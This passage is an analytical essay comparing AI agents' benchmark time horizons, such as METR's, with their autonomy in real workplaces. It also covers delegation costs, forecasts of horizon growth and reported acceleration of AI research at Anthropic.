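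A company could avoid most of this by keeping a random sample of the jobs its staff delegated in one month and giving the same jobs to every later model. This would be expensive, because the company would have to restore each project as it stood at the time and have people grade results that nobody needs anymore.

### Benchmark horizons and workplace horizons

Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmark horizons far exceed what agents manage in real work. He estimated 80% horizons from internal OpenAI and Google data and compared them with the horizons he predicted for METR's tasks from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that combines many benchmarks. For the same models, the predicted horizons were 33 times the estimate from OpenAI's data and 41 times the estimate from Google's. For the strongest model available on 1 September, the predicted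 horizon was 26.7 hours, 133 times the OpenAI estimate and 177 times the Google estimate.

Those ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. METR's formula gives 16 minutes for October, which is close to the OpenAI figure, so Naam's estimate for OpenAI looks reasonable.

The ratio of 133 is probably too high because it rests on a predicted benchmark horizon. METR has since measured a 50% horizon of about a work week, or 40 hours. If the 80% horizon is four to six times shorter, as it was for the models of 2025, it is 7 to 10 hours. This is 33 to 50 times OpenAI's internal figure, which is in line with Naam's like-for-like comparison. The gap is also wider at 80% than at 50%, where the benchmark horizon is about 18 times OpenAI's internal figure of 2.2 hours.

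Much of the remaining difference may arise because METR and OpenAI count different people's hours. METR's times come from people who are new to the project, and METR warns that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean an agent can do eight hours of an experienced employee's normal work. On METR's code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. If OpenAI's time estimates assume a researcher who knows the code, and the same ratio applies, a newcomer would need 11 to 40 hours for the tasks at OpenAI's 2.2-hour horizon. METR's figure is at the top of that range.

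This would mean that the two sets of measurements conflict less than Naam thinks, but it wouldn't help an employer much. A manager deciding whether to delegate a job wants to know how long it would take the team, and the team knows the code. The workplace horizon is the one to use for that purpose, and Naam is right to warn against reading METR's chart as a forecast of what agents will do in a company.

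Grading also accounts for some of the gap. METR reports that agents perform substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when automatic tests score it. A program can pass every test and still be too untidy to add to a real project.

After publishing, Naam added replies to three objections. One objection is that ECI might not be the ideal measure, which is somewhat persuasive because the September prediction far overshoots METR's result. Another is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the two companies he studied. Outsiders can't check this because Anthropic has not published comparable data, which Naam complains about.

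The third objection is that some delegated tasks may be impossible. This matters much more for an 80% success rate than for 50%. If 15% of the tasks can't be done by anyone, an agent has to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, but only 59% of them to reach 50%. If a fifth of the tasks are impossible, even a perfect agent can't get above 80%. This is a good objection to using the 80% figure to measure ability, but a weaker one when the question is autonomy, because a person still has to find out that the task is impossible and decide what to do about it.

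### Half as many interruptions

Even in a workplace, doubling an agent's time horizon does not double the degree of automation, as Kwa writes in the January note. The agent might need help half as often, but it will probably fail in more complicated ways, and each failure will take a person longer to sort out.

Suppose an agent on a 40-hour project needs a person's help every two hours, for 15 minutes each time. The person spends five hours on the project. A better agent needs help every four hours, but for 25 minutes each time, because the person has more work to read before finding the mistake. The person now spends four hours and ten minutes, 17% less.

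Longer gaps between interruptions do let one person run more agents. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that some AI researchers use up to $23,000 worth of coding agents a day. Someone with ten agents that each need help every two hours gets a request every 12 minutes on average. If each agent needs help only every four hours, the same person can run twenty at the same rate of interruption. The amount of unwatched work then doubles, though each problem may take longer to fix. By that measure, autonomy can grow quickly while people remain, in OpenAI's phrase, "still central to AI development".

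To convert horizons into a speed-up, Kwa says, researchers would need to know how long people spend prompting agents, waiting for them, checking their output and writing code themselves. A simple version shows why. If a job takes a person t hours, instructing the agent takes a, checking the result takes b, and the person has to redo the job from scratch when the agent fails, the person's expected time is

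T = a + b + (1 − p) × t

where p is the agent's chance of success. Take a three-hour job with 15 minutes of instruction and 30 minutes of checking. At OpenAI's March success rate of 23%, delegating it costs 3.06 hours, slightly more than doing it. At October's 46% it costs 2.37 hours, a saving of 21%. But if checking takes an hour and a half, delegation loses time again, at 3.37 hours.

Checking is quick when a test can do it and slow when a person has to judge whether an idea is good. People therefore gain least from delegating work that needs this judgment, which is also the work on which METR found models weakest. A longer time horizon doesn't change b.

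Some work also needs far more than 50% reliability. Kwa says certain critical tasks require 98% before anyone would automate them. If we extrapolate using METR's formula, an agent with a 40-hour horizon would reach 98% on tasks of about 49 minutes if β is 1, and 19 minutes if β is 0.8.

In 2025, when the best agents had time horizons of about an hour, the research group Epoch AI asked why people were still writing their own emails, most of which take much less than an hour. Its answer was partly that horizons differ between kinds of work and shrink at higher reliability, and partly that a real task is usually connected to others. An email about a possible job takes a few minutes to write, but the agent doesn't know whether the person wants the job or when they are free. A reply about a project depends on a conversation that the agent didn't hear.

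Such an email takes its author little time to write because they already know the answers. An agent doesn't gain those answers by having a longer horizon on self-contained tasks. Access to calendars and past conversations might provide them, which could increase the agent's autonomy without changing its horizon.

### Forecasts and very long projects

People who doubt that longer time horizons mean more autonomy can still underestimate how fast those horizons will grow. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a forecast that quickly failed. In January, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours, Cotra's median guess for the end of the year was 24 hours, with an 80% chance that the horizon would be under about 40. In February, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. By March, Cotra had joined METR and guessed that the horizon would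 be above 100 hours at the end of the year.

The work-week time horizon in METR's November update is well above the January median and well below Cotra's March guess. But her guess was about software tasks like those in METR's earlier suite, and the update covers only public models, so the March forecast hasn't clearly failed.

Opus 4.6 also shows that a model can have a long time horizon without being reliable enough to leave unsupervised on most long tasks. METR then had 19 software tasks in its suite that it estimated would take people more than eight hours. The model solved 14 of them at least some of the time but only four reliably.

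Cotra doubts that the time horizon remains a useful idea once tasks take weeks. Several people can't usefully share an hour of debugging, because each action depends on the one before. But in a month-long software project, one person can build the payment page while another builds the stock list. Most projects that take many months may therefore be collections of tasks that each take a few weeks. One of Cotra's colleagues has suggested measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need.

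Team time is probably a better guide to decision depth than one person's hours, because decisions that people can make in parallel don't have to follow one another. Suppose a ten-hour task takes a team ten hours, and a 1,000-hour project takes a team 200. One person's hours rise a hundredfold, but the longest chain of dependent work rises only twentyfold, so g is about 0.65. It would be lower for projects that divide more easily.

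If long projects split easily into smaller tasks, agents' autonomy could grow much faster than their time horizon. Cotra considers an extreme case in which agents that can consistently do 80-hour tasks make steady progress on projects of any size, with some agents managing and others doing the smaller tasks. Horizons of a few weeks would then be enough for projects that take people years.

Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because people on large projects rely on a shared understanding that their written plans leave out. Dividing a six-month project cleanly enough for workers who lack that understanding might take two months. But agents are cheap and patient enough to keep far more detailed records than human teams do, so the approach could work for a surprisingly large class of software projects.

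METR's tasks can't settle the question because none of them involves working with other people. Kwa asks what a three-year horizon would mean. The agent might replace a person on a three-year project while a manager gives the usual feedback, or it might do the whole job with no feedback. The same horizon could therefore describe an agent that needs a supervisor or one that doesn't.

### Faster research at Anthropic

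METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides striking evidence that agents are changing real work. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the capabilities of Anthropic's models are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a confidence interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks most of the acceleration is probably due to AI doing research and development, and it saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further.

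Readers can't check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold information that could help other AI developers. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it.

A twofold speed-up needn't involve much autonomy. If AI did a share f of the research work instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, research would go 1/(1 − f) times as fast. AI would have to do half the work to double the speed of research, 23% to reach the low end of METR's interval, and 67% to reach the high end. People could still direct and check every piece of AI's work, but because that would take time, AI would have to do a larger share to produce the same speed-up.

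The acceleration may also have causes other than AI labour. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, attributes part of it to progress becoming easier, for example through reinforcement learning. He still takes the assessment as strong evidence that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than he had expected, because agents are better at the work than he had realised and are improving faster. He is less sure that progress would then keep accelerating, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could slow it.

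Full automation would require agents to choose research directions and judge results as well as carry out experiments. The speed-up alone doesn't show how close they are to that, because faster coding and experiments would produce it too. A more direct test would compare matched research projects in which either people or agents choose the next experiment, with the results rated by judges who don't know who chose.
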